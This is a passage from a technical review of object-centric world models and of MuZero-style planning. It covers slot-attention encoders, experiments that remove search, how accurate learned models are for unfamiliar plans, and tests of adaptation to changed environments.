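The network learns without object labels. A decoder turns each slot into an image and a mask, then blends the images using the masks as weights. Training reduces the error in the blended image. On rendered scenes with up to six objects, the masks scored 98.8 for agreement with the true objects, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. A version with an ordinary network in place of slot attention scored 60.4. The measure ignores background pixels, so a mask can spill into the background without lowering the score.

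Slots, the vectors that each represent one object, are interchangeable, so an object such as a ball is assigned to one of them at random. Video versions initialize each frame's slots from those of the previous frame, which makes the ball more likely to stay in the same slot.

### Predicting the next slots

The usual way to predict a transition predates slot attention. In Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, a convolutional network produces one feature map per object, and another network turns each map into a vector $z^j_t$. Two shared networks then predict the next step:

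$$e^{ij}_t=f_{\text{edge}}(z^i_t,z^j_t),\qquad z^j_{t+1}=z^j_t+f_{\text{node}}\Big(z^j_t,\;a^j_t,\;\sum_{i\neq j}e^{ij}_t\Big)$$

One network computes the effect of object $i$ on object $j$. A second adds up these effects, takes the action applied to $j$, and outputs the change in $j$. If the agent pushes a block to the right and another block occupies the next square, the effect computed by the first network should cancel the move, and in the trained model it did. Training pulls the prediction towards the encoding of the real next frame and pushes the encodings of unrelated frames away from it.

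Kipf and colleagues measured how often the predicted state was closer to the correct encoding than to any other in a reference set. After ten steps in a world of movable 2D shapes, the structured model's predictions met this test 99.9% of the time. The rate fell to 89.7% without the edge network and to 24.1% with a single undivided state, while a model based on an autoencoder scored 6.5%. The structured model's two latent coordinates for each object also matched the object's true position, up to a linear change of coordinates.

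In Pong, however, accuracy after ten steps fell as the number of slots rose, from 11.5% with one slot to 9.5% with three and 5.3% with five. The grid world suited the structured model unusually well because its objects look different from one another and the environment specifies which one each action moves. In Pong, the action "up" isn't assigned to an object, so the model has to learn that it applies to one paddle.

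Later agents learn the link between actions and objects. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) describes COMET, which attaches the action to every object slot and passes each pair through a shared network. A Transformer then predicts the next slots. Designs that generated all the next slots from a single action vector performed poorly.

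### Robot arms that must compare objects

*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) adds slots to a Dreamer-type agent. Its dynamics model alternates between attention over each slot's history and attention among the slots in a frame. The model is trained to reconstruct future frames and to predict slots that match the ones encoded from those frames.

The test consists of eight tasks for a simulated robot arm. In four of them, the target is either a red object or the reddest one present. In the other four, the agent has to find the object that differs in colour from the others. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

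| Task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the red object | 87% | 98% | 98% |
| Reach the reddest object | 46% | 79% | 91% |
| Push the red block | 97% | 73% | 83% |
| Lift the red block | 97% | 88% | 86% |
| Reach the odd colour | 15% | 31% | 92% |
| Reach the only unrepeated colour | 14% | 16% | 70% |
| Push the odd block | 70% | 12% | 81% |
| Lift the odd block | 34% | 10% | 56% |

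Slots helped most when the agent had to compare objects. DreamerV3 was better than SOLD at pushing and lifting a block it could recognise by colour alone. The results in the last row are uncertain, with standard deviations of 25 points for SOLD and 36 for DreamerV3.

Mosbach and colleagues also replaced SOLD's slots with an ordinary convolutional encoder, and average success on the four odd-one-out tasks fell from 75% to 7%. This drop probably exaggerates the value of slots. DreamerV3 has no slots and averaged 33%, so the rest of SOLD's design may work badly without them.

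### Atari objects from a segmentation network

Atari games contain many small objects that reconstruction losses neglect. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) introduces OC-STORM, which uses a pretrained segmentation network to track objects. A person marks the important ones in about 6 to 12 frames, and the network then follows them and outputs a vector for each. The world model receives these vectors along with the ordinary 64-by-64 image.

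Representing objects separately raised the mean score of STORM, the Dreamer-type baseline, from 114% to 135% of the human level on 26 games with 100,000 steps of play. The median rose only from 42.5% to 43.8%. Scores rose in 18 games, fell in seven and stayed at zero in Freeway. Krull accounts for more than half of the rise in the mean. The same change to DreamerV3 raised its mean from 107% to 119%.

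Zhang and colleagues expected the largest gains in games where the segmentation network could find every relevant object. Those 13 games improved more, from 148% to 186%, while the others went from 81% to 83%. Without Krull, the first group's gain would be about 17 points instead of 38. The evidence for object vectors is stronger in Hollow Knight, a modern game with busy scenery. STORM's reconstructions there showed the background but not the player or the boss, and OC-STORM learned faster in most of the fights.

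The form of the object information also matters. *FOCUS* (Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) used an object-centric world model to guide a robot's exploration. Zhang and colleagues followed that idea and gave segmentation masks to STORM, but the mean score was 107%, below STORM's score without the masks.

A decoder trained to redraw frames of Boxing from two of the object vectors, one per boxer, recovered the boxers' positions and poses in new frames. This is direct evidence that the vectors describe the right objects, though the examples come from random play in a game with two distinctive figures.

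### Tree search over slots

*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) provides the closest comparison for MuZero. Its agent, ObjectZero, replaces the latent state of EfficientZeroV2, a successor to EfficientZero, with slots and its networks with graph networks like those of Kipf and colleagues. Nearly all other settings stay the same. On two robot tasks, reaching a target among distractors and lifting a block, ObjectZero did about as well as the unstructured EfficientZeroV2.

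COMET had more success. Early in training, its average score over eight tasks was higher than that of UniZero, an unstructured agent in the MuZero family. Most of its advantage came from visually simple scenes with one target and several distractors. It performed only moderately well at pushing a cube and lifting a block, which its developers attribute to an encoder that sometimes puts the cube and the background in the same slot.

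### Causal graphs and physics engines

COMET's policy and value networks also use a small causal graph, an idea from STICA, the agent in Nishimoto and Matsubara (2025), *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. The graph has three nodes: the decision, the objects that matter for it and the objects that don't. Its arrows are fixed, and the network learns a score $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1 for the chance that object $k$ matters.

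The decision's attention to object $k$ is multiplied by the object's score $\alpha_k$, and attention between objects $i$ and $k$ is multiplied by $\alpha_i\alpha_k+(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_k)$. Before rescaling, this leaves 82% of the attention between two objects with scores of 0.9, and 18% between objects with scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

STICA beat earlier agents on Safety Gym, a set of first-person navigation tasks with hazards. But STICA's graph acts on the policy and value networks, not on the dynamics, and it does not identify causes in the environment. Nishimoto and Matsubara write that they use causality to mean dependency between tokens, and COMET's developers describe their scores as learned relevance weights.

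PAIG imposes a stricter structure by giving each object an explicit position and velocity and moving it with a differentiable physics engine. Kipf and colleagues tested it on three bodies attracting one another. After ten steps, PAIG identified the right state 25% of the time, compared with 76% for their own model and 68% for a plain autoencoder. They used the settings PAIG's designers recommended without tuning them, so the result may understate what PAIG can do. The task involved only prediction, with no control.

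### Does a slot keep its object?

If each slot neatly covers one block in a picture, the encoder has divided that frame well. Following an imagined plan also requires each slot to represent the same block at every step.

Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026), in *iSEE*, tested this on LA-CATER, a set of rendered videos in which objects pass behind one another and cones cover a target and carry it away. They recorded how often a reappearing target returned to the slot that had held it before. Their method, iSEE, modifies SlotContrast, a leading video version of slot attention that COMET uses for two of its tasks. The last column shows results for a tracker trained with labelled boxes and identities.

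| Time hidden | SlotContrast | iSEE | Labelled tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–1.0 s | 63% | 95% | 90% |
| 1.0–2.1 s | 27% | 86% | 96% |
| 2.1–4.2 s | 20% | 92% | 86% |
| Over 4.2 s | 24% | 78% | 89% |
| Real driving video, 0.1–2.2 s | 29% | 48% | 87% |

SlotContrast usually loses an object that is out of sight for more than a second. While the target was hidden, the slot's predicted box overlapped the true one well enough on only 9% of frames. A box left at the target's last visible position would have done so on 58%.

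The cause is step 4 of slot attention, which rescales each slot's shares to sum to one. If the hidden ball's slot receives 1% of one visible patch and 3% of another, the rescaled weights are 25% and 75%, so the slot gets a full update from things that aren't the ball. *TSA* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the slot then drifts towards the object in front, and a different slot represents the ball when it comes back.

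Both groups stop the overwriting. Nguyen and colleagues train the model to estimate whether each slot's object is visible, and hold the slot nearly constant when the object is hidden. Paudel and colleagues hold the slot when its attention drops well below its earlier maximum. This change alone, without retraining SlotContrast, raised the overall return rate from 32% to 78%. iSEE also stores appearance and position separately, so the position of a hidden object can keep changing. A slot in iSEE can still attach to a different object that looks similar.

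These tests evaluate video encoders, and an agent can use memory to get around some of the problem. In one SOLD example, the actor attended to the goal marker's slot from 15 steps earlier, when the marker was last visible.

### Velocity and the policy

Several of these agents use encoders trained on single images, so the slot for a ball may hold its position but not its velocity. COMET and SOLD can infer velocity from slots at several time steps, but this makes the slots harder to edit. If a researcher moves the ball only in the newest slot, the dynamics model may treat the change as a very fast movement. Kipf and colleagues gave their encoder two frames at once for the three-body task, and plots of the slots suggest that they tracked velocity as well as position.

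Editing slots can move objects as intended within a model's imagination. Paudel and colleagues searched for changes to slot positions that would arrange the objects in a video into a star. The decoded objects ended about 5 pixels from their targets, down from 25, in frames 128 pixels wide. These edits show that the decoder places objects according to their slots, but they don't test the model's physics, because nobody physically pushed the objects.

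Mosbach and colleagues present attention maps as evidence that slots drive behaviour. In these maps, SOLD's actor attends mainly to the robot and the target block, and not to the distractors. This makes the target's slot a good candidate for an intervention, which is still needed because attention weights don't measure how much the action would change if the slot changed.

Planning may not require slots that separate objects cleanly. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) trained world models on SlotContrast encoders saved at different stages of training and used them to plan in PushT, the block-pushing task. Planning success rose with the quality of the slots' masks (correlation 0.96), but longer training could also have improved the encoders in other ways, so the masks may not be the reason. Planning with VideoSAUR, an older encoder that breaks objects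 into pieces and mixes them with the background, still succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 85% for the best slots. Adding the robot's own position as an input and an extra loss for predicting hidden slots closed the gap.

Nazirjonov and colleagues also changed the colours and other visual features of the objects. The slot model was the most robust, DINO-WM's performance fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. DINO-WM has no slots but uses pretrained image features similar to the slot model's, and these features probably explain much of the robustness of both models. All three models failed when the shapes changed, because a new shape responds differently to a push.

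### The price of structure

The designer has to choose the number of slots in advance, and the right number isn't always the number of objects. SOLD, for example, uses three slots for different parts of one robot. Identical objects are even harder to handle. Kipf and colleagues' extractor can't tell them apart, and OC-STORM's segmentation network may confuse them.

Calculating every pairwise effect also takes a lot of compute in crowded scenes, because ten slots have 90 ordered pairs and twenty have 380. Cluttered real scenes are difficult even with few objects. iSEE's masks scored 97 for agreement with the true objects on LA-CATER's fixed-camera videos but 49 on driving video.

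Many agents learn their slots from random play and then freeze the encoder. Random play rarely lifts a block, so in SOLD's lifting tasks a frozen encoder's representation of a block broke down as the block left the table. Mosbach and colleagues avoided this by continuing to train the encoder.

Walls, boundaries and open passages can matter in an environment but fit badly into object slots, so OC-STORM keeps the ordinary image as a second input. On Hero, a game of mine shafts and tunnels, it still scored 6,441, compared with 11,434 for STORM without the object vectors.

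## What MuZero loses when search is removed

Removing MuZero's search and measuring how far the score falls tests whether its behaviour depends on the futures it predicts. This needs a separate test because an agent's latent states could represent every object in a scene, and its unrolled states could track the real ones, without either having much effect on what the agent does.

MuZero uses search in three ways. Search produces training targets for the policy network and, in Atari games, for the value network too. It also chooses the agent's moves during training, which determines the situations the agent learns from. Finally, it chooses moves at test time.

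In 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues found early signs that these jobs differ in importance. Their trained Atari agents still played well with one simulation per move, which amounts to playing directly from the policy network. But when they trained the same kind of network on Ms. Pacman with Q-learning and no search at any stage, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. That comparison changed the training loss as well as removing search, so it could not separate the effects of the three jobs.

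### Eight tasks with search switched off

Hamrick and colleagues separated them in 2020, using ten training runs per task for each version of the agent. Their eight tasks were:

- the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero
- Minipacman, a toy version of Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes
- Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong move can make the level unsolvable
- Go on a 9-by-9 board
- three control tasks: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a simulated cheetah run, and making a humanoid stand

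The agent looked only one step ahead in its model when search was off for making targets, and sampled moves from the policy network when search was off for choosing them. None of the versions in the table searched at test time. Scores run from 0 for an untrained policy to 100 for full MuZero.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for data only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
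| 9x9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

A version limited to one-step lookahead for targets, with no search for choosing moves, had a median score of 46.7. Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training, and both uses of search in training contributed. This version still used its model to look one step ahead, so 46.7 is not quite a score without planning. Its model was also trained on one-step predictions, while the other versions were trained on five steps, so some of the gap may come from their better-trained networks.

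Search at test time added less than 13 points in six of the tasks. The exceptions were Acrobot, where the score without search was about a third of full MuZero's, and Go, where the agent's win rate against a strong amateur program fell from 72% to 40%. Sokoban's score without search was still 88.1, but the share of unsolved puzzles rose from 3% to 15%.

Hamrick and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment on five of the tasks with an added loss for reconstructing observations. Agents usually started improving sooner, but their final scores and the relative importance of the three uses of search hardly changed. The exception was Acrobot, where the agent that used search only to compute training targets had received no reward without the reconstruction loss but received some with it. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the original model was too poor for the agent to trace rewards back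 to earlier actions. If so, inaccurate unrolled states harmed the agent during training, through its targets.

### Training with shallow and small searches

Hamrick and colleagues tested how deep the training searches had to go by limiting the tree to one, two, three or five steps while keeping the number of simulations fixed. They then evaluated the policy networks without search. Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman and hurt in Minipacman, but two steps were enough for reasonable play even in Sokoban and Go. An agent trained with the two-step limit never searches further than that from a real observation, so its model's long-range drift can hardly affect what it learns from the search.

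More simulations during training helped in every task up to a point, but too many hurt performance in many tasks. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move were enough to learn well. These experiments used other targets in place of the usual visit counts, which are unreliable in small searches.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) explains why ordinary MuZero struggles with small searches. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling actions from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search that tries only the two most probable actions and picks the better one earns 0. Training the network to imitate that search would therefore make it worse, even though every value in the search was correct.

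Their agent, Gumbel MuZero, adds random noise to the policy's preferences before choosing which actions to try. Let $\ell(a)$ be the network's log-probability for an action, up to a constant, and $g(a)$ a random draw from a Gumbel distribution. The search tries the $n$ actions with the highest $g(a)+\ell(a)$, a set called $A_n$, and then picks

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A_n}\big[g(a)+\ell(a)+\sigma(q(a))\big],$$

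where $q(a)$ is the estimated value and $\sigma$ is any increasing function. Without the last term, this rule would simply sample from the policy network. The last term can replace that sample only with an action whose estimated value is at least as high, so if the estimates are right, the result is never worse on average than the network alone. In the example, two tries include the good action about 49% of the time.

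Ordinary MuZero failed to learn 9x9 Go with 16 or fewer simulations per move, and Ms. Pacman with four or fewer. Gumbel MuZero learned both games with two simulations per move. Each of those simulations tries one action and looks one step ahead, so neither agent relied on deeper predictions to choose its moves during training. Danihelka and colleagues then tested the Go agent with 800 simulations per move, so its measured playing strength could still depend on deeper predictions. The Ms. Pacman agent used two simulations in both training and testing.

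### Search in the real simulator

Guei and colleagues found that very large searches lowered scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, but they could not tell whether the dynamics function or the value network caused the drop. Hamrick and colleagues had run a test that helps separate these possible causes. They gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, first in the learned model and then in the environment's own simulator, with the same policy and value networks.

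Searching the learned model with the normal number of simulations (10 to 50, depending on the task) improved on the policy network alone by 7.4 points across seven tasks, which did not include Go. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal search. The larger searches raised scores on Acrobot and Sokoban but lowered them on Minipacman.

When the search used the simulator instead of the learned model, more simulations helped in every task except Hero. Minipacman is the most informative case because larger searches helped with the simulator but hurt with the learned model. The policy and value networks were the same, so errors in the learned model are the likely cause. In Ms. Pacman, searching with 625 simulations in the simulator more than doubled the score, but the simulator also tracks when the ghosts will become dangerous again, which the agent can't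 see.

Across all the tasks, however, searching in the simulator, which is a perfect model, raised the median score by only about 2 points over the normal agent. This does not necessarily mean that the learned models were nearly perfect, because some agents had little room to improve. The Sokoban agent, for example, already solved about 96% of its puzzles.

Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy prior and chose the action with the highest value found. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the search used the simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once, but the agent did far worse with them than when it followed its policy network alone.

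The simulator always gives the correct next position, so the problem in Sokoban must come from the value estimates. The value network learns mainly from positions that the agent's policy reaches. Breadth-first search also evaluates positions that follow from moves the agent would almost never make, and taking the maximum favours the positions whose values the network overestimates most. Chang and colleagues later found the same kind of overestimation in MR.Q.

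This breadth-first search differed from MuZero's tree search in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the collapse came from ignoring the prior and how much from taking maxima. Searching breadth-first is probably not harmful in itself. In *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard (2026) built a breadth-first search for AlphaZero-style agents that follows the policy prior at every node. In Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, networks trained with this search were as good as those trained with ordinary tree search, and training took about a third of the time.

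### Newer agents without their planners

TD-MPC2 loses more than MuZero when its planner is switched off. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) tested it on 103 simulated control tasks with three training runs each. They compared the full agent with its policy prior alone, and with a new network trained to imitate the planner.

| Task group | Full planner | Policy prior | Imitation of planner |
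|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (bodies and robots), return | 820 | 560 | 623 |
| Meta-World (robot arms), success | 84% | 82% | 87% |
| MyoSuite (muscle-driven limbs), success | 40% | 18% | 35% |
| ManiSkill2 (robot manipulation), success | 65% | 48% | 19% |

The difference from MuZero arises partly because MuZero's policy prior is trained to match the search, whereas TD-MPC2's is trained to choose actions with high estimated values. The network trained to imitate the planner recovered most of the planner's advantage on MyoSuite but only about a quarter of it on DMControl, so imitating the planner's past choices can't fully replace planning there. The ManiSkill2 figures are too uncertain to interpret, with margins of tens of points.

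Goh and colleagues built an agent that normally follows the imitating network and plans only when the latent state lies far from those the network usually visits. In one setting on DMControl, the agent planned on 18% of steps and had a return of 785, compared with 743 when it planned on every fifth step regardless of the situation. The error margins overlap, but the result suggests that planning can matter a lot for a few decisions without this showing in an average score.

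Search also remains important for making training targets in newer agents. *PriorZero* (2026) describes an agent for text adventure games that combines a language model's suggestions with a world model and tree search. The paper reports a test with search disabled and concludes that search is indispensable, because the improved targets keep learning stable when rewards are rare.

### When the policy already favours the move

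Under MuZero's selection rule, a strong policy prior can outweigh the model. Suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.95 and move B 0.05, and the model assigns the same value to every future. After 50 simulations, A will have about 48 visits. The search has only reproduced the policy, and the result would be the same if the model's predictions were wrong but still had equal values.

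For B to get as many visits as A, its extra value has to make up for its smaller bonus. With $N$ simulations split equally, the rule requires

$$Q_B-Q_A=c\,(P_A-P_B)\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+N/2}.$$

On the rescaled range from 0 to 1, that is a difference of about 0.31 after the 50 simulations MuZero uses for Atari, and about 0.08 after the 800 it uses for board games. The model's values are therefore less likely to change a confident choice in an Atari game than in Go, whether they are correct or slightly wrong.

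Relying on the policy network's prior can help when the value estimates are poor. Danihelka and colleagues tested Gumbel MuZero on the Atari game Beam Rider, which they chose as an example of partial observability. The agent did worse when they weighted the search's values so heavily that the prior hardly counted.

Even when MuZero accurately predicts what will follow a move, that prediction may not be the reason it chose the move, because the policy network might have chosen the same one without search. Comparing the moves chosen with and without search would show where search changed the choice. The scores that Hamrick and colleagues report cannot show this, because two agents can reach the same score by different moves.

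The model may still have shaped the decision earlier, by producing the targets that trained the policy network. How much a network absorbs in this way varies. *When Search Teaches Style* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied this in AlphaZero, using hand-written tactical hints at the root of the search. It switched the hints on or off separately in training and in testing, while the search stayed on. Networks trained with the hints and tested without them found the necessary defensive move in 26% of Gomoku positions, compared with 14% for networks that had never had the hints. In full-sized Go the figures were 34% and 0.6%.

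Restoring the hints raised the rate to nearly 100% in both games. The hints were designed to guarantee this, and the networks had trained for only 40 iterations, so the size of the remaining gap is weak evidence about a fully trained MuZero. The experiment does show that strong play by the complete agent isn't a measure of how much the network learned. Hamrick and colleagues didn't test a related case, in which an agent trained without search is given search at test time. Search might help an agent with a weaker policy much more.

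### Dreamer has no search to remove

All four versions of Dreamer use imagined sequences only for training, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. A trained DreamerV3 would therefore choose the same actions without its decoder, its reward predictor, its critic or the prior that predicts the next codes. Correcting errors in those networks would not affect its actions until the actor trained again. The agent would still need the encoder and the memory update, which compute the latent state that the actor takes as input.

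By contrast, TD-MPC2 predicts roughly 9,200 latent states for each action, according to *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026). The paper treats TD-MPC2's better results as evidence that using a model at test time can beat using it only in training. The comparison is weak evidence, because the two agents differ in many other ways. In the DMControl results that Goh and colleagues list, DreamerV3 has a return of 735 without planning, while TD-MPC2 has 820 with its planner and 560 with its policy prior alone.

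## Unfamiliar plans and changed environments

A search can improve on an agent's current policy only if the model can predict the results of behaviour that is rare or absent in the model's training data. Grimm and colleagues' bound on value errors does not cover such behaviour.

He and colleagues measured how well MuZero's model evaluates unfamiliar behaviour. They trained 30 agents on a balancing version of CartPole, 30 on Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and 20 on Breakout (although their list of settings shows only ten random seeds). They saved each agent at several points in training. All three environments were deterministic and fully observable, which suits MuZero's deterministic dynamics function. None of the agents had a reconstruction or matching loss.

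### Action sequences that MuZero rarely plays

The value prediction error compares the rewards that a sequence of actions really earns with the rewards that the model predicts for it. Starting from a real state at time $t$, the researchers take $h$ actions in the environment and collect the rewards $r$. They also encode the starting state, unroll the model with the same actions, and collect the predicted rewards $u$. The error is

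$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\right|.$$

CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up. If a sequence of actions makes the pole fall after four steps, but the model predicts ten steps of balance, the error over ten steps is about 6. To evaluate a whole policy, the researchers average the real and predicted reward sums over the sequences that the policy would produce and take the difference between the two averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. This measure doesn't use the value network.

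For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. The longest horizon was only as long as the training unrolls, which were ten steps in CartPole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data. No trained network would be exactly value equivalent, so the growth of the error is more informative than the fact that it is above zero.

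The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in CartPole (256 sequences, with two actions available) and of four actions in the other two environments. At each state they ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to play them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and at every stage of training. The pattern became clearer later in training, possibly because the policy was then less random and left more sequences untried.

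Many unlikely action sequences are bad, and an agent can avoid them without knowing their exact values. He et al. therefore also tested policies that were worth finding. They saved versions of each agent during training and used each version's model to evaluate the other versions' policies. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate for later policies. This is a serious weakness for planning, because the later policies are the improvements that an early search would need to find.

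The mismatch was less visible in Breakout, where five steps contain few rewards that could distinguish two policies. It was clearer over 50 steps, but the errors were also much larger everywhere, as expected for unrolls five to ten times longer than those in training.

### Search without the policy prior

To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network in MuZero's search with random play inside the model, so that good value estimates could not make up for a poor model. They ran this search with the learned model and with the true one, and for each they compared the usual policy prior with a uniform prior, which favours no action.

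With the uniform prior, the learned model gave some useful guidance in CartPole, but much less than the true model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely, though the same search worked with the true model. With the policy prior restored, searching the learned model improved on the policy network in CartPole and Lunar Lander, but again by less than searching the true model. In Breakout it never beat the policy network. Bad value estimates had caused Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search to collapse, but this search used no value estimates, so its failures must come from the learned model.

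This is a harsher test than ordinary play. The simulated games in Lunar Lander could last 128 steps, nearly 13 times the length of a training unroll, and the model is least accurate for actions like the random ones used here. MuZero's normal search, which uses its value network, did substantially better than its policy network throughout training. The failures show that the model can't support planning from scratch, but they don't show that it is useless in MuZero's normal search.

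The policy prior seems to help by keeping the search where the model is accurate. He et al. tested this in CartPole after 2,000 training steps and found smaller value errors along paths searched with the policy prior than along paths searched with a uniform prior. The policy prior imitates the search that generated the training data, so a high prior for a move is a rough sign that the model was trained on similar moves and predicts their outcomes accurately.

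The same protection limits how far a search can improve the policy. If a better plan consists of five moves and the policy network gives each a probability of 5%, the whole plan has a prior probability of about 3 in 10 million. The search will rarely reach the end of it, and when it does, the model will probably misjudge the plan. A plan that differs from the agent's habits in only one move is much easier to find. Once the agent has played it, the new data can make the model accurate for that plan too, so MuZero may still improve a lot through a series of small changes.

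Jinke He and colleagues speculate that the model may help MuZero mainly by giving it a more powerful way to compute values and policies, rather than by discovering new plans. Their experiments are compatible with this idea but don't test it directly.

### A local change in reward

A model can also become wrong because the environment changes after training. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test of this called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), inspired by neuroscience experiments on planning in people and animals. The environment has two goals at opposite ends, T1 with a reward of 4 and T2 with a reward of 2, so a trained agent usually heads for T1. The researchers then cut T1's reward to 1 and let the agent train only in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave. Finally, they place the agent midway between the goals.

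An agent with an accurate model and thorough planning should head for T2 immediately, since it has already learned the route and the reward there. An agent without a model has to relearn its values by revisiting the middle. The LoCA regret counts the agent's training steps at this stage, weighting each by the share of test episodes that fail to reach T2 in time. In a small grid world, a method that stored its model in a table and planned exhaustively had a regret of 0, compared with about 39,500 for Q-learning.

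Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on MountainCar, with T1 at the top of the hill and T2 at the bottom of the valley. With the best settings, its regret was about 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method. MuZero clearly reused some of what it had learned, but it did not switch goals at once. Doubling the search to 100 simulations made little difference. PlaNet could not learn the original task, so the test could not measure how it adapts.

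*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the fault may lie in MuZero's value network rather than its dynamics function. From the middle, either goal is 80 to 120 steps away, but a search with 50 simulations can reach at most 50 steps ahead, so it has to rely on the value network. MuZero computes new value targets only for states in recorded episodes, so practice near T1 does little to correct the values in the middle, which still reflect a reward of 4. As a result, even a model that predicted T1's new reward perfectly might not change the agent's route.

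Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated arm with two targets, using images as input. Both agents mastered the original task, but neither adapted when it changed. Here the reward predictions themselves were wrong. When DreamerV2 kept all its recordings, it continued to overestimate T1's reward because it was still training on outdated examples. When the researchers cleared the recordings at the time of the change, DreamerV2 learned the new reward but could no longer predict rewards accurately everywhere else.

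*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) solved this problem by deleting data more selectively. When the agent enters a situation it has recorded many times, the method discards only the oldest examples of similar situations. Similarity is measured by a separate network trained to place states close together if one action leads from one to the other. With this change, both DreamerV2 and PlaNet came close to optimal performance after T1's reward fell. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 for T1, compared with about 2.5 when it kept a large ordinary set of recordings.

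So the agents originally failed because of how they managed their data, not because their latent states couldn't represent the new task. The tasks were fairly easy, though. The arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, random behaviour explored the environment well enough, and only the reward changed. These experiments don't show whether either agent could adapt if a door closed or the arm became heavier.

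### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

In the benchmark *AnyGoal*, models train on recordings of experts performing one task, then plan for a different task in the same environment with the same physics. In PushT, the experts approach a block and push it, while the new task Avoid-T requires moving around without touching the block. The benchmark has eight such variants of four original tasks. Statistical checks confirm that the individual positions and actions are familiar from training, although many of their combinations are rare.

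The table gives planning success for six of the tasks, averaged over three random seeds. The last column gives results for a model that received the true state instead of images.

| Task | LeWM | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | True-state model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (original) | 85% | 85% | 74% | 93% |
| Avoid-T | 27% | 85% | 11% | 100% |
| Stack-T | 46% | 32% | 41% | 71% |
| Insert-Peg (original) | 27% | 70% | 35% | 74% |
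| Avoid-Peg | 28% | 74% | 37% | 92% |
| Extract-Peg | 6% | 24% | 11% | 17% |

The true-state model solved every Avoid-T problem, so the recordings contained enough information to learn the necessary dynamics. LeWM and DINO-WM must have lost some of that information between the image and the plan. On Stack-T and Extract-Peg, which require precise contact with an object, even the true-state model did much worse than on the original tasks, so better encoders alone would not fix those failures.

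Prediction error was a poor guide to success rate. On Avoid-T, DINO-WM's error over one model step rose by only 14%, while its success rate fell from 74% to 11%. The true-state model's error was 476 times as large on Stack-T as on PushT, where it was only 0.000005, but the model still solved 71% of the Stack-T problems.

One possible cause is that a model can predict expert recordings well without learning what each action does. An expert who is far from the block in PushT nearly always moves towards it, so the current image is enough to guess the next one. To look for this shortcut, the researchers gave LeWM different actions from the same starting state and measured how much its internal predictions changed. The predictions changed less in regions where the experts' behaviour was most constrained. This fits the explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that a small response to an action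 is not necessarily wrong.

### How planners find a model's mistakes

Choosing the plan with the best predicted result favors plans that the model overrates. Suppose an agent has a familiar plan worth 0.6, which the model values correctly, and some unfamiliar plans, each worth 0.3. The model's estimates for the unfamiliar plans are right on average, but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.15.

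| Unfamiliar plans considered | Highest estimate among them, on average | Chance of choosing one | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | Nearly 100% | 0.30 |

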